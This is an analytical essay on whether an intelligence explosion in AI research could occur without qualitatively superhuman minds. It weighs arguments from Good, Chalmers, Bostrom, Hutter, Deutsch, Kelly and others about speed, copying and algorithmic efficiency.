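# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Needs Qualitative Superintelligence

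## The question and the argument it tests

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the work of designing AI systems and so speed up their own improvement. The classic prediction is that machines will build smarter machines, which will build still smarter ones, until they far surpass human intelligence. Many people doubt that any machine could think in a qualitatively better way than the best human thinkers. If they are right, the classic prediction fails, but some form of intelligence explosion may still be possible. A machine only as able as a good human researcher might still work faster, run as thousands of copies, and find ways to do the same work on less hardware.

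### The classic argument

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make. His passage describes only one round of this process. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition, in which the second machine designs a third and the third a fourth, is implicit.

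The starting point matters a good deal here. Good's definition puts the first machine above every human being in every intellectual activity before the explosion begins, and his argument does not cover machines that merely equal people. Someone who thinks that no machine will ever surpass the best human thinkers can grant each step of Good's inference and still reject the conclusion, since on that view the machine he begins with will never exist. (Good himself remarked that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and man the advantage in imagination. A sceptic today might draw the line in much the same place.)

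The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with a lower starting point. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels:

- AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument is that there will be AI; that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. These claims hold only if nothing, such as a war or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

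Only the last of these steps is an explosion, and the argument for it is by induction. The first machine that is both above human level and more intelligent than its maker exceeds its maker by some amount δ. If each machine can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, enough generations will lead to AI++. This argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He concedes that the thesis could fail, because intelligence might have an upper limit or the gains might shrink. For example, a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker might build one only 5% more intelligent than itself, which builds one only 2.5% more intelligent again. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises much more than a fifth above its starting level, however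 many generations there are.

Two remarks that Chalmers makes in passing bear on the doubt about better minds. He stipulates that intelligence and speed are conceptually independent, so making a machine faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent. A machine that reasons exactly as a competent engineer does, but a thousand times as fast, is AI on this scheme and not AI+. He also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to Ray Solomonoff's 1985 argument that machines designing faster processors would shorten their own design cycle. He calls the two "logically independent of each other", meaning that either could happen without the other. A speed explosion is therefore consistent with there being no minds above human level, but this leaves open whether a speed explosion is at all likely.

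Whether speed should count as intelligence is partly a matter of definition. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether one program is more intelligent than another if both give the same outputs for the same inputs but the first is faster. He also considers what happens if intelligence has a ceiling, as chess does, since nobody can play better than perfectly. Players who reach such a ceiling can differ only in their speed and in the information they have. Sceptics about superhuman minds imagine roughly this situation, with the ceiling at or near the level of the most intelligent people.

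### Three ways of being better

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom instead used the word to cover speed, which he counted as one of three forms of superintelligence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) reproduce his definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the three forms to ways one baker can be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

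A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's example is an emulation, a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, running on fast hardware. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), he says that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. That is plausible, since four hours at that speed would give it 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep. But the example gives no reason to think the thesis would be better than one the original brain would have written.

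A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing system. This is a high standard, because existing systems include companies, universities and governments. Collectives do best at work that can be divided into parts. The ordinary bakers of a town, working together, might feed a hundred thousand people by noon, but they cannot shorten the time one cake needs in the oven.

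Quality is the contested form of superintelligence. Bostrom describes a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", which the reading guide explains by the difference between humans and other animals. A dog would not learn algebra even with an extra century or the company of a thousand more dogs. In the bakery, this would be a cake that no other baker could produce with any amount of help. "Qualitative superintelligence" is best kept for a mind that can do what no human could do given any amount of time. This is somewhat stricter than the guide's definition, which covers tasks that humans cannot do in practice. The stricter version is useful here because if a person could solve a problem in nine hundred years, a fast enough machine of merely human quality could solve it too, so the machine's success would not be evidence of a better kind of mind.

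Bostrom thought each of the three forms could eventually produce the other two. For example, a vast team of fast human-level minds would in time work out how to build a qualitatively better mind. If qualitatively better minds are impossible, that part of his claim is false, but speed and numbers could still each produce the other.

### Two senses of "intelligence explosion"

In the strict sense, which Good and Chalmers had in mind, an intelligence explosion is a chain of machines, each more intelligent than the one that built it, that ends far above human level. Such an explosion requires qualitative superintelligence by definition, because extra speed does not count as extra intelligence and the last machine in the chain is as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice. No measurement of chips or research productivity could change this. A moderate sceptic might accept a machine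 slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person, in which case the chain begins and then stalls.

"Intelligence explosion" also has a broad sense, now common in research on the automation of AI research and development (R&D), and in this sense the question is open. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define the explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that packs years of advances into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academic researchers in the field, and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Their definition concerns the pace of progress and its cause. They also expect the process to produce superhuman systems, but one can reject that forecast and keep the definition. They grant that making the definition precise enough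 to measure is tricky and remains to be done.

They focus particularly on the software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone drives the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. An improved program can resume research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. This version is also the clearest test of the sceptic's doubt, since new factories can't explain the acceleration.

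One might object that the broad sense changes the subject. Ord makes a similar complaint about recent mathematical models in which the efficiency of AI systems grows. He writes that such a model "isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion at all" and that it describes an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion. He is right about the terminology, but he still thinks the models are useful as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could at every stage also do research that makes them more intelligent, and the best path would presumably combine gains in efficiency and intelligence. For a sceptic who denies that machines can exceed human quality, the gains in intelligence end at the human level. Ord's lower bound is then close to the full estimate, which gives the sceptic a reason to take these models more seriously.

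Chalmers had already restated the argument so that it doesn't depend on a single measurable thing called intelligence, which some people think does not exist. His version uses any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. His example is programming ability. If some other ability that people care about rises along with the self-amplifying one, it will explode too. He still required machines to exceed humans in the chosen capacity, but the form of the argument allows that capacity to be "amount of competent research done per day". A machine can exceed any human in this capacity by being fast, and a group of machines can do so by being large.

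### The computing terms

Compute is the amount of calculation that a stock of chips can carry out. AI developers use it mainly for training, inference and experiments. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer or to write code for its own developer. In experiments, developers test research ideas, often at small scale, before committing a large training run to them.

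Algorithmic efficiency, written *A* in the simple growth models, is the amount of work of a given quality that one unit of compute yields. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by *A*. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and each copy of its AI researcher needs ten of them, so it can run 1,000 copies. If someone finds a way to run the same model at the same quality on five chips, *A* and effective compute both double. The company can then run 2,000 copies on the chips it already owns, though each copy is no smarter than before.

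Chan and colleagues define an improvement in inference efficiency as a fall in the compute needed to run a system of a certain capability, and an improvement in training efficiency as a fall in the compute needed to train one to a given capability. A gain in inference efficiency gives a developer more workers of the same quality, while a gain in training efficiency lets the developer train a more capable system with the same compute. If quality cannot rise above the human level, that use of the training gain stops helping once the system reaches that level. They also separate efficiency improvements, where a new system does the old tasks about as well with less compute, from capability improvements, where it does tasks that its predecessors could not do or does them better. They say it is unclear how a single number *A* should weigh one against the other. This is easier in one respect without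 qualitative superintelligence, because once machines have matched people at everything, nearly all the remaining progress is in efficiency.

### The argument without a leap

With these terms in hand, one can state an argument for an explosion in the broad sense that never mentions a mind better than a human one:

1. Machines can do every task of human AI researchers at human quality.
2. Developers can speed these machines up and copy them.
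3. More research labour brings more AI progress.
4. That progress yields still more research labour, fast enough to outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Conclusion: AI progress accelerates.

Premise 1 requires AI to match humans at every task, including choosing what to work on and judging whether a result is real. It does not require AI to exceed humans, so in Chalmers's terms it requires AI but not AI+.

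The second premise draws on ordinary facts about software. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists two relevant advantages of AI systems: more compute can speed up their internal processing, by running each chain of steps faster or running more chains in parallel, and they can be copied without loss. A copy can include the system's memory state as well as its code. Human researchers have no equivalent, since each of them needs decades of upbringing and education and takes most of what they have learned with them when they leave. How far AI systems can be sped up and copied depends on how much compute each copy uses.

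Chan and colleagues support premise 3 by imagining the reverse. If there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This is a good reason to think that labour matters at its present level, but a weaker reason to think that ten times more labour would help as much as ten times less would hurt. Added researchers may have to wait for resources they share, as extra cooks in a restaurant may have to wait for the same stove.

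Premise 4 is needed to show that progress keeps accelerating. If the first three premises are true and the fourth is false, automation greatly increases research labour and progress speeds up, but the pace then levels off or falls as the easier ideas run out. A large enough jump could still squeeze several years of advances into several months, which would technically meet the broad definition. For the pace to keep rising, research must raise efficiency so that more machine researchers can run on the same chips, and these must raise efficiency again by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields where research has become harder, so that a constant rate of progress has taken more and more researchers to sustain.

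The same authors name four frictions that work against the process: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. Any of them might be enough to stop an explosion, but none of them is a claim that better-than-human minds are impossible. Someone who thinks such minds are impossible may well believe in one of the frictions too, but has to argue for it separately. Doubt about superhuman minds does not affect premises 2 to 4, and it affects premise 1 only if it is really doubt about whether machines can match people.

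## What people deny when they deny superintelligence

People who think superintelligence is impossible give different reasons, and those reasons matter more here than their shared conclusion. One of them implies that machines *could* match human researchers. Others, if true, would also weaken one of the four premises: that machines can do every task human AI researchers do, that developers can speed up and copy these machines, that more research labour brings more progress, and that this progress adds research labour fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of the work.

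### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, argues that no mind could understand anything that human minds cannot. He makes this argument mainly in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes the central passages. In them, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply more, much as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no automation could supply, then part of the world is closed to explanation, and Deutsch thinks that believing this is in effect an appeal to the supernatural.

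In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argues for this from the fact that the brain is a universal computer. With the right program and enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Even if a better mind had a special part for concepts that we cannot form, that part would itself be a computer, sending signals to the rest of the brain. A device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so a person who lacked the part could have the device added.

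Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise both. He uses AGI to mean a machine that creates new explanations as people do.

The step from computing to understanding is the doubtful one. One reader in the online discussion says that, with unlimited paper and time, he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still not understand the result. Another correctly points out that Deutsch distinguishes universal computation from universal explanation, but then the claim that humans are universal explainers needs its own support. In the book, Deutsch guesses that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he allows that other levels of universality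 are conceivable. But general explanation, consciousness and related attributes all seem to have arrived together in humans, and he knows of no plausible argument that one can be achieved without the others.

A further difficulty is that a person with a notebook may not be equivalent to a mind that holds the same material in view all at once. A third reader imagines slowly adding hardware to his brain until he could understand anything. His future self still could not explain it all to his present self, any more than he could have explained the mathematics of semiconductors to himself in kindergarten. Deutsch can answer that this is only a difference in memory, but a difference in memory may sometimes look exactly like a difference in kind to the mind with less of it.

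Patel pressed Deutsch on the differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and people at that level have trouble with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thinks that, brain damage aside, they have the necessary hardware but lack the knowledge and culture. Patel countered that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that something nobody has measured, such as how adults respond to a child at a certain age, might explain this. That reply is strained, and Patel's simpler explanation, that some people have less cognitive power than others, is at least as good. But the dispute matters less than it seems, because Deutsch's universality limits what minds can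 eventually do, not how quickly they do it. Even if every healthy person could in principle learn quantum theory, one might need three years and another three hundred.

Premise 2 needs only that second kind of difference. Deutsch's argument also supports premise 1. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, published by Joseph Walker, he says that a universal computer can perform any computation that a physical object can, so a program that does what a human mind does must exist, though finding it is the hard part. A consistent follower of Deutsch should therefore accept that machines can in principle equal the best human researchers, but deny that they can be better in kind.

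In Strange Loop's podcast episode *The beginning of infinity*, Deutsch agrees that faster hardware would bring faster progress, though not in all work. A pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will get through ten times as much thinking, but an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite will still wait three years. He adds that humans can use fast computers too, and in the 2019 essay he calls it a fallacy to see better hardware as a danger specific to AGIs. This argument answers the fear of being outpaced only if people get the same speed-up inside their own heads, which a faster laptop does not provide. It does not answer the prediction of acceleration, because if human thought also sped up, there would be even more research labour.

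Deutsch is much less impressed by copying. When his hosts suggested a billion minds as able as his own, he said that having two might be an advantage. He argued that people are valuable because they differ, and that an exact clone would compete with the original for the same job. He would rather have two lifetimes one after the other than two at once. He also thinks that an AGI would be a person with rights, would own the computer it runs on, and would seldom want to copy itself, since a running copy needs a share of the original's hardware. These objections have force, but the legal one applies only to machines that society treats as persons, and copies compete less once they work on different problems. A laboratory with a long list of untried ideas, for example, can use many people with the same training.

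His better argument against relying on numbers is historical. He says our ancestors had creative minds for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress because their cultures suppressed innovation. A larger population does help, but he thinks it has never been the biggest factor, and he asks readers to compare ancient Athens with the rest of the world at the time. This is evidence against any version of premise 3 that assumes more minds automatically mean more discoveries. The argument is weaker when applied to machine researchers in a modern laboratory, because they would start with the institutions and habits of criticism that prehistoric people lacked.

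In the dialogue that Walker published, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that runaway AI seems remote because machines can gain knowledge only as fast as real-world processes such as clinical trials allow. Deutsch agreed, and called a runaway "one of the least plausible parts" of the scenario in which AI destroys humanity. He argued that a machine must do experiments to improve its own hardware, and experiments take time however fast it thinks. This objection has force against an explosion that depends on new chips. A software intelligence explosion uses existing chips, and its experiments run on computers. Those experiments still take time and compute, so the objection partly applies there too. But it is an objection to premises 3 and 4, and someone who believed in qualitatively better minds could also make it.

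### A ceiling on intelligence

Another reason for doubt is that intelligence may have an upper limit. Hutter builds up to this idea in *Can Intelligence Explode?* with simple cases. In one, the world consists only of games of noughts and crosses, where the aim is to win or, failing that, to draw. Perfect strategies exist, and a program can easily learn them by playing against itself. Nothing could play more intelligently than that program, so there would be no intelligence explosion in this world even if the players became a million times faster.

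Chess also has a perfect strategy, called minimax, in which the player searches every line of play to the end of the game, assuming that each side always makes its best move. Nobody can do this in practice because there are too many lines. Chess players can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

Hutter thinks the real world may resemble chess. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which researchers have turned into a score between zero and one. This score, written Υ, is an agent's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines could only approach it, and their scores would rise more and more slowly as they got closer.

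Whether a ceiling on intelligence rules out an explosion in the strict sense depends on how intelligence is measured. Hutter shows that replacing a score *I* by 1/(1 − *I*) turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, so slow progress towards a ceiling becomes growth without limit. He finds the original scale more natural for chess, where 0.999 is hardly better than 0.998, but in a fiercely competitive society a tiny lead might decide who survives. Chalmers makes the converse point that an intelligence that explodes on one scale may barely rise on a logarithmic one, so he asks for a scale that roughly fits our ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent than whom.

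A ceiling on intelligence does little to help the sceptic unless it is close to the human level. The speed of travel also has a ceiling, but that did not stop people from building aeroplanes. Hutter considers the possibility that people are already close to the best achievable score and writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." He doubts it because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good argument that this sequence should end with us.

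Chalmers considers several ways in which humans might be at a limit point. We might be as intelligent as anything can be, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that bound. (A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and neither restriction applies to a data centre.) Or we might be at a local maximum, where every small change to our minds would make them worse even though better minds are possible. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in so many dimensions that some small change would probably be an improvement, and that designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a very different design once they have seen it. Or better minds might be possible but beyond our ability to build. He finds none of these very plausible in advance, though he does not claim to have refuted them.

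*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists similar objections from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, including a possible physical bound on intelligence. Walsh also complains that believers in the explosion treat the human level as a critical threshold for no good reason. If he is right that the human level is nothing special, there is also no good reason to expect intelligence to stop there. But the human level still matters to the version of the argument that needs no leap to qualitative superintelligence, because at that level machines can replace the people who currently do the research, wherever humans stand among possible minds.

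Of the people discussed so far, only Deutsch gives a reason for putting the ceiling at human level. He thinks a mind either has a general ability to explain things or has none, and that humans already have it. A sceptic who argues for a low ceiling therefore has a stronger case with Deutsch's argument than with an appeal to limits in general, but must also accept what Deutsch concedes about speed.

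Much could still change if intelligence were capped at human level. Chalmers notes that scanning and simulating brains is a poor route to minds above that level, because beyond a certain point a better simulation is only a more faithful copy. But he expects that simulated brains on fast hardware, or in large clusters, could greatly speed up research. He also writes that a limited rise in intelligence, together with a large rise in speed, would produce "at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion". Hutter considers using extra computing power only to add more minds. Each mind's intelligence stays bounded, but he grants that a larger society can produce more inventions in the same time.

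Hutter calls an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even if algorithms improve. He uses the term in the strict sense of a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level, so his remark leaves open how much faster a society of human-level minds might make discoveries.

A ceiling on algorithmic efficiency, unlike a ceiling on intelligence, would stop the process. If today's methods already extracted nearly all the useful work that a chip can do, researchers would have little efficiency left to find, and premise 4 would fail however brilliant or numerous they were. Doubts about superhuman minds are not evidence that this is the case, because a person can be sure that nobody will ever out-think Einstein and still have no opinion about how much computation a language model wastes.

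### Tasks with little room for improvement

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that particular tasks have a nearby ceiling on performance, even if intelligence in general does not. They accept that machines far outclass people at chess, but think few real-world tasks allow such a gap. In many tasks, they argue, the outcome depends so much on chance that trained people already perform close to the best possible level. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections.

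Greater intelligence can improve some forecasts only slightly. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could obtain, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Forecasters often measure error as the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and have an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A decent forecaster who says 65% has an expected error of 0.2125, which is only 0.0025 higher. No extra intelligence will reduce the 0.21, because it comes from uncertainty about the election that no obtainable evidence can remove.

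How many tasks are like this is an empirical question, and this example favours Narayanan and Kapoor. A better forecaster could gain much more in a field where people have overlooked usable evidence. But even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most tasks, the four premises require a machine to beat a trained person only at speed and cost. A system that forecasts no better than a good human team, but produces ten thousand forecasts in the time the team takes to produce one, greatly increases the supply of forecasts.

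Their point has some bearing on AI research. Researchers often have to guess which of several promising ideas will still work in a much larger model. If the answer is partly unpredictable, better judgement can improve the odds only so far, and somebody has to run the experiment. This limits the value of a genius in the laboratory, human or artificial. It also means that large numbers of merely competent machine researchers might spend much of their time waiting for results. But AI research as a whole does not look much like predicting elections, because a developer who finds a way to run the same model with half the computation can measure the improvement and keep it.

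### Intelligence without a single scale

Some critics think it is confused to picture intelligence as a ladder, with animals at the bottom, people further up and superintelligence above them. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects to Bostrom's drawing intelligence as one rising line, like loudness in decibels. On his website, The Technium, Kelly concludes, "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) had already described human intelligence as a society of several intelligences that occupies a small corner of the space of possible minds.

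Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but his conclusion doesn't follow. If one runner is faster than another over every distance, we can call them the better runner without deciding how to weigh sprints against marathons. Similarly, a machine that was better than people at every mental ability would clearly be smarter than people. The comparison becomes unclear only when the machine is better at some abilities and worse at others. And if human minds occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, that is hardly a reason to think that nothing else in that space surpasses them.

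Chalmers had answered the objection in advance with the version of his argument that relies on a self-amplifying capacity instead of intelligence. He calls this capacity *G*, and the other capacity that people care about, such as some form of scientific reasoning, *H*. He defines the terms as follows:

- *G*(x) is how much of the capacity a system x has. *G*′(x) is the highest level of *G* that x could give to a system it builds.
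- *G* is self-amplifying, starting from us, if *G*′(us) is greater than *G*(us), and if any later system with more *G* than another also has at least proportionately more *G*′.
- *G* "loosely tracks" *H* if enough *G* guarantees any level of *H* that one might name.

Because *G*′(us) exceeds *G*(us), we can build a first machine with δ times our own level of *G*, where δ is greater than 1. That machine then has at least δ times our capacity to build systems with *G*. Since we could build a machine at its level, it can build one at δ times that level. Repeating this step produces the explosion, in which the level of *G* after *n* generations is at least δ<sup>n</sup> times our own. If each generation gains 10%, *G* rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If *H* reaches the level that interests us only after *G* rises a thousandfold, that takes 73 generations. This again assumes that nothing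 stops the systems from using their abilities.

Chalmers also weakens the conditions so that Kelly's point about variety is less of an objection. The links between capacities need to hold only within one family of designs that can keep producing members of the same family, not for every possible mind. *G* also doesn't have to bring *H* directly, as long as it brings the capacity to build systems that have *H*. For example, a brilliant designer who isn't especially happy might still be good at designing happy systems. Chalmers admits that whether these links hold is a substantive question. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, and a self-amplifying skill at programming might bring no skill at making peace.

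The definitions also allow *G* to be the amount of competent research done per day, and a whole group of machines to count as one system. The argument then requires that the group can build another group that does more research, and that doubling a group's research at least doubles the output of the best group it can build. That is a demanding condition, closely related to premise 4, and it fails if the difficulty of making discoveries rises fast enough.

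The choice of *H* matters too. If nothing can exceed human quality, then *H* cannot be the depth of the best idea a system can have, because no amount of research per day will raise that above the human level. But *H* can still be the number of drug candidates tested on a computer in a week, or the number of programs rewritten to run on half the hardware. Someone who doubts that minds can be qualitatively better than ours can therefore accept an explosion in some capacities and deny it in others, and Chalmers's version of the argument allows for this.

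Some of Kelly's other claims bear more on the premises than his attack on the single scale does. He says that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either. Pinker argues similarly in his dialogue with Deutsch that specialised systems are more efficient and that nobody needs one machine to do everything. But a collection of specialists would be enough for premise 1, provided that between them they covered every research task, including deciding what to do next. Kelly also thinks that cost will constrain any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another medium. This is a real challenge to premise 2, because copies that cost more than human researchers would not add much labour. Finally, he says that intelligence is only one factor in progress, which bears on premise 3. Each of these claims needs evidence about costs or about how research works, and the idea that intelligence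 has many dimensions does not support any of them.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a related case in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that intelligence is always adapted to a situation. It depends on a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and most of what a clever person can do comes from tools and knowledge that civilisation has accumulated. He thinks even an excellent brain would achieve little in isolation, so he doubts that a machine could become vastly capable just by redesigning its own mind.

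This objection is serious for Good's lone machine but weaker for machines working inside an existing company, with its code, data and written records. Those machines would have most of the surroundings Chollet considers necessary, though not a body. Chollet's other objection applies to them too. He regards science as a system that already improves its own tools, and observes that it has needed exponentially growing resources to maintain roughly steady progress. If AI research behaves the same way, more machine labour may only offset the growing difficulty, in which case premise 4 fails. This argument does not depend on Chollet's theory of intelligence, so even someone who thought intelligence was a single number could make it.

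### The claim that machines will not match researchers

Someone who expects machines to equal people could hold any of the views so far. A stronger kind of sceptic denies premise 1, for reasons ranging from metaphysics to the track record of current systems.

The most metaphysical denial is the claim that no machine could do what a brain does. Chalmers reviews the best-known versions. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols. Chalmers rejects these arguments but says that they can be set aside without being settled. If Penrose is right, engineers could build devices that use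 the same quantum processes, and if Dreyfus is right, they could build systems that do not follow symbolic rules. The philosopher John Searle's worry that a perfect imitation of a brain might still lack a mind does not matter for an intelligence explosion, since a machine can find a better algorithm whether or not it understands anything.

The remaining view is that the brain is not a mechanism. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for a non-physical process that affects behaviour and that nothing artificial could replace. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should eventually be able to produce it too. The date remains uncertain, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

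Deutsch accepts machine minds in principle but denies that present AI leads to them. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin) summarizes a talk in which he called AGI inevitable but very hard, and said that progress in AI is not progress towards it. In his essay, he explains that developers improve a chess program by increasingly narrowing its search to moves that serve a fixed goal. A creative thinker may need to change the goal, and nobody can know in advance which ideas a new problem will require. He told Pinker that a machine built in 1900 to find new sources of electricity would have failed if its designers had left it unable to think about uranium.

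In 2025 Deutsch applied the same reasoning to current chatbots, in reply to an AGI test that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had proposed for a future model called GPT-8. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he said human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", whereas a program turns a prompt into an output. The forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments …* argues similarly about language models: "Scaling improves pattern recognition. It does not create explanatory universality."

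If this is right, it counts against premise 1, which covers choosing research problems as well as solving them. But neither Deutsch nor the forum post offers a way to measure whether a system chooses problems well. Deutsch distrusts tests for AGI and expects the sign of its arrival to be a published theory of how creativity works, so his position is hard to refute by pointing to anything a machine does. For premise 1, however, only the results matter. If experienced researchers who did not know the source judged a system's research questions to be as good as their own, it would make no difference to the pace of research whether the system chose its motivations in Deutsch's sense. If machines fail at choosing problems but succeed at the rest of the work, people would have to keep choosing them, and the effect on the pace would depend on how much this slows the rest.

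The empirical doubt is the easiest to check and the quickest to go out of date. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that no system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. In experiments designed to produce it, modest gains levelled off after one or two cycles, and human teams conceived every major change of architecture between 2023 and 2025. He concludes that the intelligence explosion remains what it was in 1965, an elegant possibility that nobody has observed.

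El Louadi is describing the systems of those years, and a claim that begins "no system has ever" may stop being true with the next system. Even for the period he covers, his evidence is weaker than he thinks. The premises concern what happens *after* machines can do all the research, so both sides would expect no explosion before then. He adds that spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top, and the decline may reflect the exam more than the models. His spending figures are more useful because they fit the view that progress is getting more expensive, which is a problem for premise 4.

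The table sets out each claim in its plainest form. Where a writer combines several claims, they have separate rows.

| Claim | What it denies | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can explain anything explicable, so minds differ only in speed and memory | Qualitative superintelligence | All four premises, with some support for premise 1 in principle |
| Intelligence has a ceiling near the human level | A chain of ever more intelligent machines | All four premises |
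| Trained people are already close to the limit on many tasks | Large gains in quality on those tasks | All four premises, unless AI research has little left to find |
| Intelligence has no single scale | That "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning | All four premises, and Chalmers's argument from *G* and *H* |
| Intelligence depends on its surroundings | That a lone machine could improve itself without limit | All four premises for machines working within existing institutions |
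| Science needs ever more resources for steady progress | Premise 4, if AI research follows the same pattern | Premises 1 to 3, and a temporary speed-up |
| No machine can do what a brain does | Premise 1 | Automation of part of the research |
| Present methods cannot produce a creative researcher | Premise 1 for systems built by those methods | Premise 1 for later systems, and premises 2 to 4 |
| No machine has yet shown sustained self-improvement | That an explosion had begun by late 2025 | All four premises as claims about the future |

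## Faster thinking and shorter research cycles

Even Deutsch, who denies that any mind could be better in kind than ours, accepts that a machine could think faster. There is an argument that speed alone could cause an intelligence explosion, even if machines were no more able than the engineers who design chips today.

### A series that ends after four years

The argument starts from Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips become about twice as powerful every couple of years. This happens because people work on chips. Suppose that machines as able as those people took over the work, and that they ran on the chips they designed. Their first doubling of chip speed would take two years, as it does now. They would then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thought would take them only one calendar year. The third doubling would take six months and the fourth three, and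 the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2<sup>n</sup>) years have passed. This is always less than four, so every doubling finishes before the fourth year ends.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, made this argument in 1996. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a mailing list post, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) quotes his conclusion that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". Yudkowsky later opened an essay with the series of doublings behind this conclusion, and Papworth (2005) reposted the beginning in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky first says that computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years *of work*, and finally every two *subjective* years of work, and the whole argument depends on this last change.

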